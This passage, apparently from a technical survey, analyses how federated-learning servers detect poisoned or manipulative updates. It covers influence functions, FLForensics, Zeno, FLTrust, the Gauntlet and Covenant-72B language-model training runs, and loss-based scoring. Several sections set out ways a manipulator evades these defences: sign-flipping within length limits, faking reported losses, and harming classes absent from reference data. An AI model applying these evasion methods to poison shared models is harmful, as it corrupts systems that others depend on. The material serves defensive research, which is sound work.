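Suppose the server multiplies participant i's cost by a weight w before adding up everyone's costs. With w = 1 the participant counts fully, and with w = 0 it is gone. Let x̂(w) be the best model for a given weight. The gradient of the weighted total is zero at x̂(w), and it has to stay zero as w changes. Differentiating this condition at w = 1 gives

H · dx̂/dw + gᵢ = 0

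where H is the curvature of the total cost (its matrix of second derivatives) and gᵢ is the gradient of participant i's cost, both at the fitted model. The model therefore moves at the rate −H⁻¹gᵢ as w rises. Removing the participant lowers w by 1, so if the rate stayed the same all the way down, the model would change by

H⁻¹gᵢ

This is the *influence function*. The server has to invert H only once to get an estimate for every participant.

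For the earlier reports of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, with squared distance as the cost, the best value is 2, and the last participant's gradient there is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. Each cost has a curvature of 2, so H is 10 and the estimated change from removing that participant is −8/10 = −0.8. The true change is −1. The estimate is too small because H still includes the removed participant's curvature. The other four costs have a total curvature of 8, which gives the correct change of −8/8 = −1. The influence function omits the factor 1/(1 − h) in the exact deletion formula, where h is the participant's leverage.

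With a leverage of 0.2 the error is modest. Now suppose one participant supplies nine tenths of the data and reports 6, while everyone else reports 1. The fitted value is 5.5, and removing the participant would lower it by 4.5. The influence function gives 0.45. The table shows the size of the change for other shares of the data:

| Participant's share of the data | Fitted value | True change | Estimated change |
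|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 5.95 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

Once a participant holds more than half the data, its estimated influence falls while its true effect keeps growing. This happens because a dominant participant pulls the model so close to its own reports that its gradient there is almost zero. A server that ranked participants by estimated influence would therefore put one with 99 percent of the data below one with 20 percent. The estimate is least accurate for the participant whose data the others cover least.

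Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, restore the missing factor for each training example. They tested this on logistic regression, a simple model for choosing between two classes, using images, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the examples and refitted the model to measure the true effect. The ordinary estimates were typically too small, while the rescaled ones were mostly close to the true effect. When all examples have similar leverage, the ordinary estimates are all too small by a similar factor, so their ranking can still be right, but on a set of cat and dog photographs the ranking was wrong too.

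Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy theorem requires that no example contribute far more curvature in any direction than all the others together, which is a condition on data coverage. They also found that rescaling gave a much better estimate of the effect of a single mislabelled image, but they don't expect it to be a secure general defence against poisoned data.

The correction has to cover all of a participant's examples together, as in an exact leave-one-out check. If the dominant participant above holds 90 of 100 examples, each example has a leverage of 0.01. Correcting the examples one by one and summing the results raises the estimate from 0.45 to only about 0.455, although the true change is 4.5.

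### Following influence from round to round

The influence function describes a model at its minimum. Xue and colleagues instead follow a participant's influence through training. For each participant c, the server keeps an estimate ε of the difference between the model without c and the actual model, and updates it after every round:

ε_new = M · ε_old + (this round's average without c − this round's average with c)

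The first part is what remains of c's earlier effect after the others have trained for another round. The second is c's effect in the current round. If another participant takes m local steps with learning rate η, each step multiplies a small difference in the model by I − ηH, where H is now the curvature of that participant's own loss. M is the weighted average of the products of these m factors over everyone in the round except c.

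Suppose the participant has nine tenths of the data and everyone takes one local step per round with η = 0.1. The curvature is 2, so M = 0.8. Each round moves the model a fifth of the way towards 5.5 with the participant, or towards 1 without it, so the second part is always −0.9. Starting from zero, ε becomes −0.9, then −1.62, then −2.20, and approaches the true change of −4.5. The method is correct here because M contains only the other participants' curvature.

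In this kind of model, M also shows how well the other participants can repair past damage. If they have no data on a direction, their curvature there is zero, so the difference remains however long they train.

Neural networks can have negative curvature, which makes a small difference grow. Xue and colleagues assume that the loss is twice differentiable, that its curvature lies between two bounds λ and Λ, and that the participant's true influence is bounded. Their error bound depends on

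γ = max(|1 − ηλ|, |1 − ηΛ|)ᵐ

The error stays bounded if γ is below 1, but the bound grows linearly with the number of rounds if γ equals 1 and exponentially if γ is above 1. In one small network, the estimate for a single layer reached about 10¹¹ by round 200. The proposed remedy is to check each layer separately and drop the first part of the formula for any layer where the estimate starts to grow. This keeps the estimate finite, but it discards the effect of everything the participant did in earlier rounds for that layer.

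Calculating curvature matrices would take far too much computation, so participants send the server gradients for 50 random examples from each local step, and the server approximates the curvature from those. Participants do no extra computation because they need these gradients anyway, but with the two or five local steps in the experiments, they upload 100 or 250 additional vectors, each as long as an ordinary update. Xue and colleagues call the overhead slight, which is hard to accept for a large model on a phone. Gradients for single examples are also likely to reveal more about private data than one combined update.

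The server can't verify these gradients either. Tang and colleagues consider curvature information from participants too hard to verify to use directly in federated learning. The M used to score a manipulator excludes its false gradients, but those gradients can distort the other participants' scores.

Xue and colleagues tested the estimate by retraining the models without individual participants and comparing the true change in test loss with the estimated change. The correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.986 for logistic regression on synthetic data, 0.796 for a simplified network and 0.620 for a convolutional network on handwritten characters. In the last case, the estimate accounts for only about 38 percent of the variation in the true effects, which is enough to choose whom to investigate but weak grounds for excluding anyone. The tests also didn't include a manipulator.

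Without a server, there may be nobody who can keep such a record. *DICE* (2025) points out that when participants exchange models directly, influence spreads from neighbour to neighbour during training, and estimates based only on the change in loss after training miss this spread.

### Accuracy in deep networks

Ordinary influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) cites earlier findings that the estimates don't approximate leave-one-out retraining well in such networks. They are closer to estimating how the finished model would change if its loss on the removed example were raised while its parameters and predictions were kept close to what they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*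 (2026) therefore interprets a score as the model's response to giving an example more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

Randomness makes influence harder to estimate, since two training runs on the same data can give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, then differentiate through every step of training. They removed random 1 percent subsets of the training data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that one such calculation predicts how removing any subset of the training data affects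 a given test question, and addresses how to recover the results for many questions at once.

A first-order estimate can be very accurate in a deep network, at least for small removals, and much of the error in earlier methods came from their shortcuts. However, a federated server can't do this calculation alone, because it requires the gradients of individual training examples at every step. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data's weights changes the gradients only slightly. And removing a hospital that holds half the data is a much larger change than removing a random 1 percent.

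Cheaper methods work from a record of the training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested two of them by actually leaving an example out of one training step and continuing to the end. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Allowing for this made the estimates considerably better. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects, and each range covers several learning rates:

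| Model | Assuming plain gradient descent | Allowing for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.02 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.67 |

In every case the estimates were best at the lowest learning rate. They were also better for late training steps than for early ones, because errors accumulate over the steps that follow. This suggests that a manipulator who acts early and then behaves normally would be harder to trace.

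Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training data in language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full text collection and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. For test questions that only the first model got right, they measured what share of the ten training sentences that influence functions ranked highest came from the removed set. For one construction, the share was up to 86 percent. For another it was only 30 percent, although a plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts it was at most 35 percent.

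Most of the other sentences were partly relevant. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they often mentioned only Paris. Influence functions can therefore find related data on average but still identify the wrong source in a particular case. This is a serious limitation when the source is a participant facing an accusation.

### Filtering updates during training

How much these errors matter depends on what the server does with the estimates. It can use them to filter updates during training, trace the cause of a harmful prediction afterwards, or measure how much each participant contributed.

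For filtering, Tang and colleagues leave out curvature. The server computes the gradient of the loss on its own validation data and uses it to estimate how much a fixed-length step in each update's direction would lower that loss. It rescales each round's estimates to scores between 0 and 1, blends each score with the participant's earlier ones, and uses the result as the participant's weight in the average.

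Tang and colleagues tested this with 100 participants on CIFAR-10. When 70 percent of participants had wrong labels on most of their images, the method reached 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 44.3 percent for plain averaging. When 60 percent added strong random noise to their updates, it reached 56.1 percent, compared with 36.7 percent. The method didn't help when participants trained on images with small changes designed to mislead the model. In the hardest of those tests, it reached 55.0 percent and plain averaging reached 56.0 percent. Tang and colleagues explain that such updates can point in much the same direction as honest ones.

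A lone manipulator can exploit the score in two other ways. The score doesn't depend on an update's length, but the average does, so a participant with a good score can still shift the average by sending a very long update. A participant can also build up a good record before it starts manipulating. On CIFAR-10, each new score makes up 30 percent of the running score, so a participant with a perfect record still has a score of 0.7 after ranking last in a round.

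### Tracing a wrong prediction with FLForensics

A server that investigates after training can start from the harm itself. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method called FLForensics for targeted attacks that have got past other defences. It works like this:

1. During training, the server saves the shared model and the participants' updates at regular checkpoints, by default every ten rounds.
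2. After training, somebody finds an input x to which the model gives a wrong label y. For each saved model wₜ, the server computes the gradient of the loss for x with label y. A lower loss means that the model is more inclined to give the wrong answer.
3. The server multiplies this gradient by each participant's update gᵢₜ at that checkpoint and adds up the results: sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gᵢₜ, where αₜ is the learning rate. A high score means that the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.
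4. It computes a second score, sᵢ′, in the same way for a different input with the same label y. Random noise is good enough for this.
5. It groups participants with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average sᵢ is positive. It then flags each group whose ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for all these groups together. Participants who don't fit into any group face the same threshold.

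The second score protects honest participants who have many examples of the label y. Suppose the model wrongly labels a truck as a bird. A participant with mostly bird photographs pushes the model towards "bird" for any input, so it might score 4 on the truck and 4 on the noise. A manipulator who targeted the truck might score 5 and 1. With equal numbers of each kind of participant, the overall ratio of noise score to truck score is 5/9, or about 0.56. The manipulators' ratio of 0.2 is below this, and the honest participants' ratio of 1 is above it.

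Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one of tweets, with three attacks on each. Each test had 100 participants, or 40 for the smallest dataset, and a fifth of them were malicious. FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 tests and between 95 and 98 percent of them in the other four. With only the first score, it wrongly flagged 11 to 13 percent of the honest participants on CIFAR-10. It also worked when an attack had succeeded even though the server used a median or trimmed mean during training.

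In one case where FLForensics missed a tenth of the attackers, retraining without the flagged participants cut the attack's success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 percent. Accuracy rose from 81.9 to 82.8 percent.

The theorems behind the method assume that the loss is close to linear around each saved model and that every participant takes part at every checkpoint. They also define an attack as requiring that, at every checkpoint, a malicious update makes the wrong answer at least as likely as any honest update does, and makes label y no more likely for the other input. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the experiments are the better evidence.

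Detection got worse when attackers attacked in only some rounds. When they attacked with a probability of 20 percent in each round, the method missed 35 percent of them, but the attack also worked only 20 percent of the time. When they attacked every tenth round, the method found them all but also flagged 12.5 percent of the honest participants, and the attack worked 11.6 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between being effective and being hidden, which is plausible for the attacks they tried. But an average success rate may not mean much for an attacker who cares about a single input.

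FLForensics doesn't work for untargeted sabotage, where the wrong prediction has no special connection to the saboteur's updates. The model's ordinary mistakes could also make its results wrong, so Jia and colleagues added a test for whether an input was a target. The test was right for 48 of 50 target inputs and 49 of 50 others.

They never tested a single manipulator because they held that attacks by a small fraction of participants don't work. In a group of ten, however, one participant is a tenth of the total, and the 2018 experiments showed that one participant can succeed. The grouping step would need to change for this case because it required at least seven participants per group, so a lone manipulator could only appear outside every group. If the bird photographers were then the only group with a positive score, their ratio would equal the overall ratio and the server would flag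 them all. Something like this may explain why 12.5 percent of honest participants were flagged in the test with rare attacks, which is ten people's worth of data out of 80.

The server also needs to store individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation and took 15.2 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Somebody also has to notice that a prediction is wrong, which may never happen if only the manipulator has data about it.

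### Measuring contribution

Tracing only has to separate the culprit from everyone else on one prediction, but when a server uses influence to reward participants, the size and sign of each estimate also matter. Partway through training, Xue and colleagues removed the participants with the least favourable estimated influence. Removing 30 percent of participants raised accuracy from 53.9 to 55.7 percent in the logistic regression test, and removing 5 percent raised it from 76.1 to 76.5 percent with the convolutional network. The estimates were good enough to identify a group whose removal improved accuracy, which is much easier than setting a fair payment for each member.

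Even an exact influence score may not show why a participant scored low. If removing a participant from a round doesn't increase the loss, *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) describes that participant as "redundant or potentially harmful".

Omitting the factor 1/(1 − h) can also deprive a participant with unusual data of most of its reward. In the earlier example, if payment were proportional to the ordinary influence estimate, the participant with 99 percent of the data would receive about a hundredth of what its true effect would earn. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate estimates could lead to unfair compensation and "unwarranted blame".

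## Scoring updates on data the server holds

The server can test an update directly on a set of examples that it holds and trusts, called reference data. It adds one participant's update to a copy of the current model and measures the loss on those examples before and after. If the loss falls, the update improves the model on those examples. If the loss rises, the server can reject the update or give it less weight.

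The rejection tests described earlier compare two combined models, one with and one without a participant. Scoring on the server's reference data instead gives each update its own score, independent of the other participants' updates. When two participants' updates conflict, the reference data can serve as the third source for deciding between them. Because the server trusts this data, it can also help when most participants manipulate their updates.

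### The loss before and after

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed an early version of this score. For an update Δ, it is

score(Δ) = L(w) − L(w + ηΔ) − ρ‖Δ‖²

where w is the current model, L is the loss on the reference data and η is the step size. The last term is a penalty for length, because a long update does more damage if it is wrong.

Suppose the model has one parameter, w, currently 0, and the reference loss is (w − 2)², which is currently 4. If we ignore the penalty, an update that moves w to 0.1 lowers the loss to 3.61 and scores 0.39. An update that moves w to −0.1 raises the loss to 4.41 and scores −0.41.

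The server ranks the updates by score, drops the b lowest and averages the rest, where b must be at least the number of manipulators. With ten participants and b = 1, a manipulated update can stay in the average only if the server drops an honest one that scored no higher. Any manipulated update that stays in is therefore at least as good as some honest update, as measured by the reference loss. If b is high enough, this works with only one honest participant.

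The server picks its examples after the updates arrive, so a manipulator can't fit its update to those particular examples. Each round needs very few examples. Xie and colleagues used four images per round in their experiments with 20 participants.

The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the reference loss equals the true loss on average. To meet this assumption when participants hold different data, the paper gives the server everyone's data. This is realistic when a coordinator hands out parts of its own dataset to volunteers, but a federated server doesn't have the participants' data.

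### Replacing the loss difference with an inner product

Computing a new loss for every update takes time. A Taylor expansion gives a cheaper approximation:

L(w + ηΔ) = L(w) + η∇L(w)·Δ + (η²/2)ΔᵀHΔ + …

where ∇L is the gradient of the reference loss and H is its curvature. For a small step, the terms from η² onwards hardly matter, so

L(w) − L(w + ηΔ) ≈ −η∇L(w)·Δ

In the example, the gradient at 0 is −4, so a step of 0.1 should lower the loss by 0.4. The loss actually falls by 0.39, and curvature accounts for the difference. The approximation fails for a step of 5, where it predicts a fall of 20 but the parameter overshoots and the loss rises from 4 to 9. An exact before-and-after test would reject this update even though it points the right way, so that test also works best with small steps.

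The server needs only one reference gradient to score every update by inner product. The influence estimates that Tang and colleagues use for filtering are based on the same inner product.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, used it for asynchronous training, in which the server changes the model as soon as any update arrives. There is then no group of updates to rank, so each one has to pass a fixed test. The server rescales the update to the length of the reference gradient v and accepts it if the angle θ between the update and the direction that lowers the reference loss satisfies

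cos θ ≥ ρ/η − τ/‖v‖²

where τ is a tolerance that the server chooses. The test doesn't need to know who sent the update or how many participants manipulate.

Here the convergence theorem allows the reference data to differ from the training data, but its error bound includes the average squared gap between their gradients, multiplied by a factor that seems to shrink with smaller training steps. However, the theorem also requires a penalty ρ that grows as this factor shrinks. If the factor falls well below 1 and the tolerance is small, the server rejects even an update that points in exactly the right direction. So the guarantee can't be much better than the match between the reference data and the real task.

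### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, turned the idea into a way of weighting participants. The server trains on its own reference examples in each round, just as a participant would, and gets an update Δ₀. It then does three things with each participant's update:

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between that update and Δ₀. This is the participant's trust score, and a negative cosine counts as zero.
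2. It rescales the update to the length of Δ₀, which removes any advantage from sending a long one.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In the five-update example from the section on robust aggregation, the honest updates are (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and their average is (2, 3). If the server's own update also happens to be (2, 3), the honest trust scores are all at least 0.98. If the manipulator sends (12, −7), its score is 0.06 and the result is (2.02, 2.90), an error of 0.10. If it sends (−2, −3), its score is zero and the error is 0.03. Most of the rules that only compare participants did much worse on these updates, but they didn't have a perfect reference.

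Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, usually with 100 participants, a fifth of them malicious, and 100 reference examples on the server. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging without an attack misclassified 16 percent of test images. FLTrust's error rate was between 18 and 20 percent with or without an attack, including one designed specifically against it, while the coordinate-wise median's error rate reached 82 percent. Because the reference doesn't depend on an honest majority, FLTrust also withstood the existing attacks on handwritten digits when 90 percent of participants were malicious.

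The server's 100 reference digits were good enough for judging updates, but they could not replace the updates. A model trained only on those digits had an error rate of 21 percent, compared with 5 percent for FLTrust.

The theory is less informative than the experiments. It assumes a convex loss and reference data from the same distribution as every participant's data. Its error bound also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to reference examples. With a million parameters and 100 examples, the bound is hundreds of times larger than the typical noise in a gradient, which is too loose to be a useful guarantee for a neural network.

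### Gauntlet: scoring strangers

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system used to train a language model that anyone could help train. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens. Participants, called peers, register without approval and use their own hardware. A validator takes the server's role and scores updates by loss. The scores determine who gets paid and whose updates enter the model.

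The model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators scored 5 peers, and the model was updated with contributions from the 15 peers with the best scores so far. The scoring has several parts.

The main part of the score is the change in loss when the validator applies a peer's update, measured on a random sample of the training data. The validator uses a smaller step than in real training. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps often produced negative scores and inconsistent rankings. This fits the Taylor expansion of the loss, in which the benefit of a good direction grows in proportion to the step size, but the curvature term grows with the square of the step size.

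Even so, a peer's score varied widely from round to round. Comparisons between peers within a round were more reliable, so the validator ranks the five peers instead of adding up their scores. It feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises when it ranks above others, and the peer keeps its rating through rounds in which nobody tests it.

All updates are public, so if the validator used loss scores alone, a peer could submit a copy of another peer's update and score just as well. To prevent this, the validator assigns each peer its own training data for the round and computes two loss scores for its update, one on the assigned data and one on random data. An update usually improves the model most on the data it was trained on. The validator records +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped less, and keeps a running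 average μ of these values. If a peer that trains on its assigned data earns +1 on 80 percent of its updates, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier earns +1 on about half, so its μ stays near zero. The peer's final score is μ times its rating.

The validator also runs quick checks on many more peers. Each peer has to submit its update on time and in the right format, and send two parameter values from each of the model's tensors (blocks of parameters) to show that its copy of the model is up to date. Every training step in this run moved each parameter up or down by the same amount α, so the average difference between the peer's values and the validator's, divided by α, is roughly the number of steps the peer's copy is off. A result above three is a failure. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

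Finally, the 15 selected updates are rescaled to the same length before being averaged, and the model uses only the sign of the average for each parameter. A peer therefore can't take over a round by sending very large values.

### What Gauntlet's tests leave open

The finished model did about as well as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text, and they were within half a point of each other on two other tests.

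Lidin and colleagues also simulated the rating with three peers. One followed the standard procedure, one trained on twice as much data, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The rating placed the peer with more data above the standard one and the peer with the outdated model below it. This shows that the rating can distinguish more useful from less useful work, but none of the three peers was trying to do damage.

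They acknowledge two remaining risks. A peer may do harm that the scores don't detect, or it may send one bad update before the validator can lower its rating. The second risk is real because the validator tests only 5 peers per round. If it picks them at random from 25, a given peer goes untested in 80 percent of rounds and has about a one in three chance of going untested five rounds in a row, keeping its old rating in the meantime.

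A single bad update can do little in this system, because even a peer that controlled a whole round could move each parameter by only one ordinary step, and there were 20,000 rounds. Harm that doesn't show up in the scores is more serious because it can continue over many rounds.

A normal length and a good score don't rule out strong influence over a small part of the model. Suppose the other 14 selected peers agree on the sign for every parameter and spread their updates evenly. To reverse the sign for one parameter, the manipulator needs a value more than 14 times as large as each of theirs. Since its whole update can't be longer than anyone else's, it can do this for about one parameter in 14² = 196, or about 6 million in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. For the rest it can send tiny values with the right sign. Gauntlet also uses only signs when it computes the loss score, so if all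 parameters matter equally, this update scores just 1 percent less than an honest one. This calculation ignores the compression that peers apply to their updates, and reversing 6 million signs may not achieve anything useful.

The assigned-data test can show that a peer trained on its assigned data, but it can't rule out that the peer added something else to the update.

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run, in which peers connected over the ordinary internet trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Participation was open, but each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run.

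Gauntlet again chose the contributors, but peers now trained for 30 steps between exchanges, and their assigned data could overlap. Model updates no longer used only the signs of the average, so the length of each peer's update mattered more. The system scaled updates relative to their median length, which one manipulator can't shift far. This is similar to norm clipping, except that the peers' own updates set the cap.

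The table compares the result with two models of similar size trained in conventional data centres. The figures are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Covenant-72B, 1.1 trillion tokens | LLM360 K2, 1.4 trillion tokens | LLaMA-2-70B, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
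| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The comparison isn't controlled, since the models used different data and training methods, and LLaMA-2 was old by 2026. But the run shows that strangers can train a large model together without ruining it, which nobody had shown at this scale.

It is much weaker evidence of resistance to manipulation, because nobody knows whether anyone tried to manipulate the model. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. Some of the other 7.5 may have been slow, faulty or merely worse than the rest rather than malicious, and the system accepted at most 20 updates per round. The published results cover test scores, communication speed and participation, all of which would hardly change if a saboteur taught the model one wrong answer.

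### Harm outside the reference data

A loss score depends only on the model's performance on the reference examples. Suppose the earlier model has a second parameter, and its true loss is (w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ − 2)², but the server's examples contain information only about w₁. Starting from (0, 0), an honest participant sends (0.1, 0.1) and a manipulator sends (0.1, −0.1). Both updates lower the reference loss by 0.39 and have the same length, so no threshold, ranking or length limit can separate them, even though the manipulator's update moves w₂ away from its correct value of 2.

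Comparing directions can even favour the manipulator. In the FLTrust example, suppose the server's update is (2, 0) because its data contain no information about the second parameter. The honest participants now get trust scores between 0.45 and 0.71, while the manipulator that sends (12, −7) gets 0.86. The manipulator cuts the model's movement in the second parameter almost in half, from 1.62 to 0.89.

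Reference data can also include too few examples of some kind of input for the server to notice damage there. If an update raises the loss by 5 on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 reference examples, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. A random sample of 1,000 examples probably won't include that kind of input. Gauntlet's random samples of web text have this weakness for any rare subject.

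Cao and colleagues tested how much imbalance FLTrust can take. They kept 100 reference examples but took a growing share of them from a single class. With ten classes, 10 percent is balanced. The table gives error rates on test images when a fifth of the participants used the attack designed against FLTrust, and when nobody attacked:

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
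|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Guessing among ten classes would give an error rate of 90 percent. Moderate imbalance did little harm. When 60 percent of the server's examples came from one class, it still had four or five of each other class, and the digit model was still usable under attack. The model was no longer usable when the server had only about two of each. The bottom row shows that poor coverage can ruin training even when every participant is honest, because the server then scores good updates against data that represents the classes poorly.

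These attackers tried to make the model worse at everything. A targeted saboteur needs to change far fewer answers, and if it leaves the rest unchanged, checking the model's accuracy on inputs it didn't target can't detect the attack. The stealthiest of the 2018 attacks usually passed such a check.

Some evidence suggests that reference data can help against attacks they contain no examples of. Cao and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of the server's examples, and it worked at most 3 percent of the time on any of the six datasets. One possible reason is that a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so training in a backdoor also changes how the update relates to ordinary examples. Another is that the attackers multiplied their updates by the number of participants, and FLTrust undid this by rescaling them. When Cao and colleagues left out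 the rescaling, the attack raised the error rate on digits to 94 percent. The limit on length therefore probably explains much of the protection, and a patient attacker that stays within it would be a harder test.

### How little reference data is enough

Several recent defences need only a handful of examples. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, use one per class. With so few, a loss or an error rate would be too noisy, so the server looks at how well a participant's model separates the classes internally:

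1. It runs each example through the model up to the layers that make the final decision, which gives one vector per class, and scales each vector to length 1.
2. It computes the cosine between every pair of vectors and puts the results in a table, called a Gram matrix.
3. It squares all the entries, adds them up and takes the square root. A high result means that the model represents different classes in similar ways.
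4. It discards the 30 percent of models with the highest results and averages the others.

For ten classes, the result is about 3.2 if all the vectors are at right angles and 10 if they are all the same.

With 500 participants, a tenth of them malicious, the method reached 72.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed to hide among honest updates. Reject on negative impact, the older test that compares combined models, reached 67.9 percent. Under another attack, the older test did slightly better. Fixed discarding is a drawback in a small group, though, because with ten participants and one manipulator, the server throws away three models, at least two of them honest.

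Even if the server needs only one example per class, its data must still cover every class. When Wu and colleagues left some classes out of the server's data, the method still worked against certain attacks, but it failed on all three datasets against an attack that keeps the manipulated models at a normal distance from the honest ones. They also found that attackers who know the method's test can get past it, but that combining the test with a trimmed mean limits the damage.

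The size of the reference set therefore matters less than what it includes. The argument behind *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* makes this precise. Suppose the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the reference set. That loss can't exceed the average for the honest participants' models. If the reference loss and the true loss never differ by more than δ, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest models' average true loss, because switching between the two losses adds at most δ each time. This holds however the other models were made and however many of them are malicious.

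The bound δ on the gap between true loss and reference loss is hard to guarantee because it has to hold for every model a participant could send. A manipulator will look for a model where the gap is large. If a class is missing from the reference data, a model can misclassify examples of that class with increasing confidence. Its true loss then rises without limit while its reference loss stays the same, so no finite δ exists.

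The experiments avoided this problem by giving all ten participants and the server data from the same distribution. The server grouped the models into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster and averaged those in the low-loss cluster. On CIFAR-10, where the server had 5,000 images for scoring, accuracy with five malicious participants was about 65 percent under each of three attacks, compared with 67 percent without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST with false labels, accuracy was 88.7 percent, compared with 43.1 percent for Multi-Krum. These are good results for a group in which half the participants are malicious, but they depend on the server having data that covers what the participants hold, which the experimenters ensured.

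Reference data are easy to collect in some applications. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create them, and a company can pay people to label a hundred digits. It is much harder for a disease that only one hospital treats, because the server would have to get records from that hospital, the participant it wants to check. Wu and colleagues suggest that all participants could contribute examples to a shared set, but then a manipulator could contribute too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its reference data are poisoned.

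### Losses that participants report themselves

A server without any reference data could ask participants for the loss on their own data. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026), each participant sends its average training loss with its update. The server computes the relative change since the previous round, |ℓ_new − ℓ_old|/ℓ_old, and flags a participant if the change is very large, which may indicate sabotage, or if it is very small and the loss isn't already low, which may indicate that the participant isn't training. A flagged participant gets less weight for a fixed number of rounds and regains its full weight if it isn't flagged again.

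This takes almost no computation, and the losses come from the data that the server lacks. But each participant controls the number it reports. A saboteur can report losses that fall by a steady 10 percent per round (2.00, 1.80, 1.62) and send any update it likes. The server can't check the reported losses against the updates because it has no data on which to measure the loss.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with five participants, one of which falsified its reported loss in a way that produced sudden jumps. Accuracy after 20 rounds was 84 percent, compared with 41 percent for plain averaging. Plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so a false report alone can't have lowered its accuracy. The runs must have differed in some other way, or that participant's updates must also have been faulty, but the paper doesn't explain which. The experiment didn't include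 a participant that sends a harmful update with a believable loss, as a manipulator who knew about the check would.

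## When honest participants hold different data

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and only one treats a certain rare disease. On the parameter for this disease, that hospital's update is 1 and the other nine updates are 0. The server would receive the same ten numbers if that hospital had no such patients and had fabricated its update.

A rule that uses only updates can't keep the honest hospital and exclude the imitator, because their updates are identical. A randomized rule that keeps the honest hospital's update 95 percent of the time keeps the imitator's just as often. Watching for many rounds doesn't help either, because a manipulator can invent a set of patient records and follow the protocol faithfully on them. Giving the update half its normal weight would halve both the imitator's damage and the honest hospital's contribution.

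How much this costs depends on what the other hospitals know. Suppose hospital A's data put the best value of the disease parameter at 1 and hospital B's put it at 0, and one of the two is lying. The other eight have some relevant patients, whose data also point to 0. If A is lying, the right answer is 0. If B is lying, the right answer is the average of A and the eight, weighted by their numbers of relevant patients:

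| Relevant patients at the other eight, combined | Right answer if A lies | Right answer if B lies | Smallest error the server can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as many as at A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| As many as at A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A tenth as many as at A | 0 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

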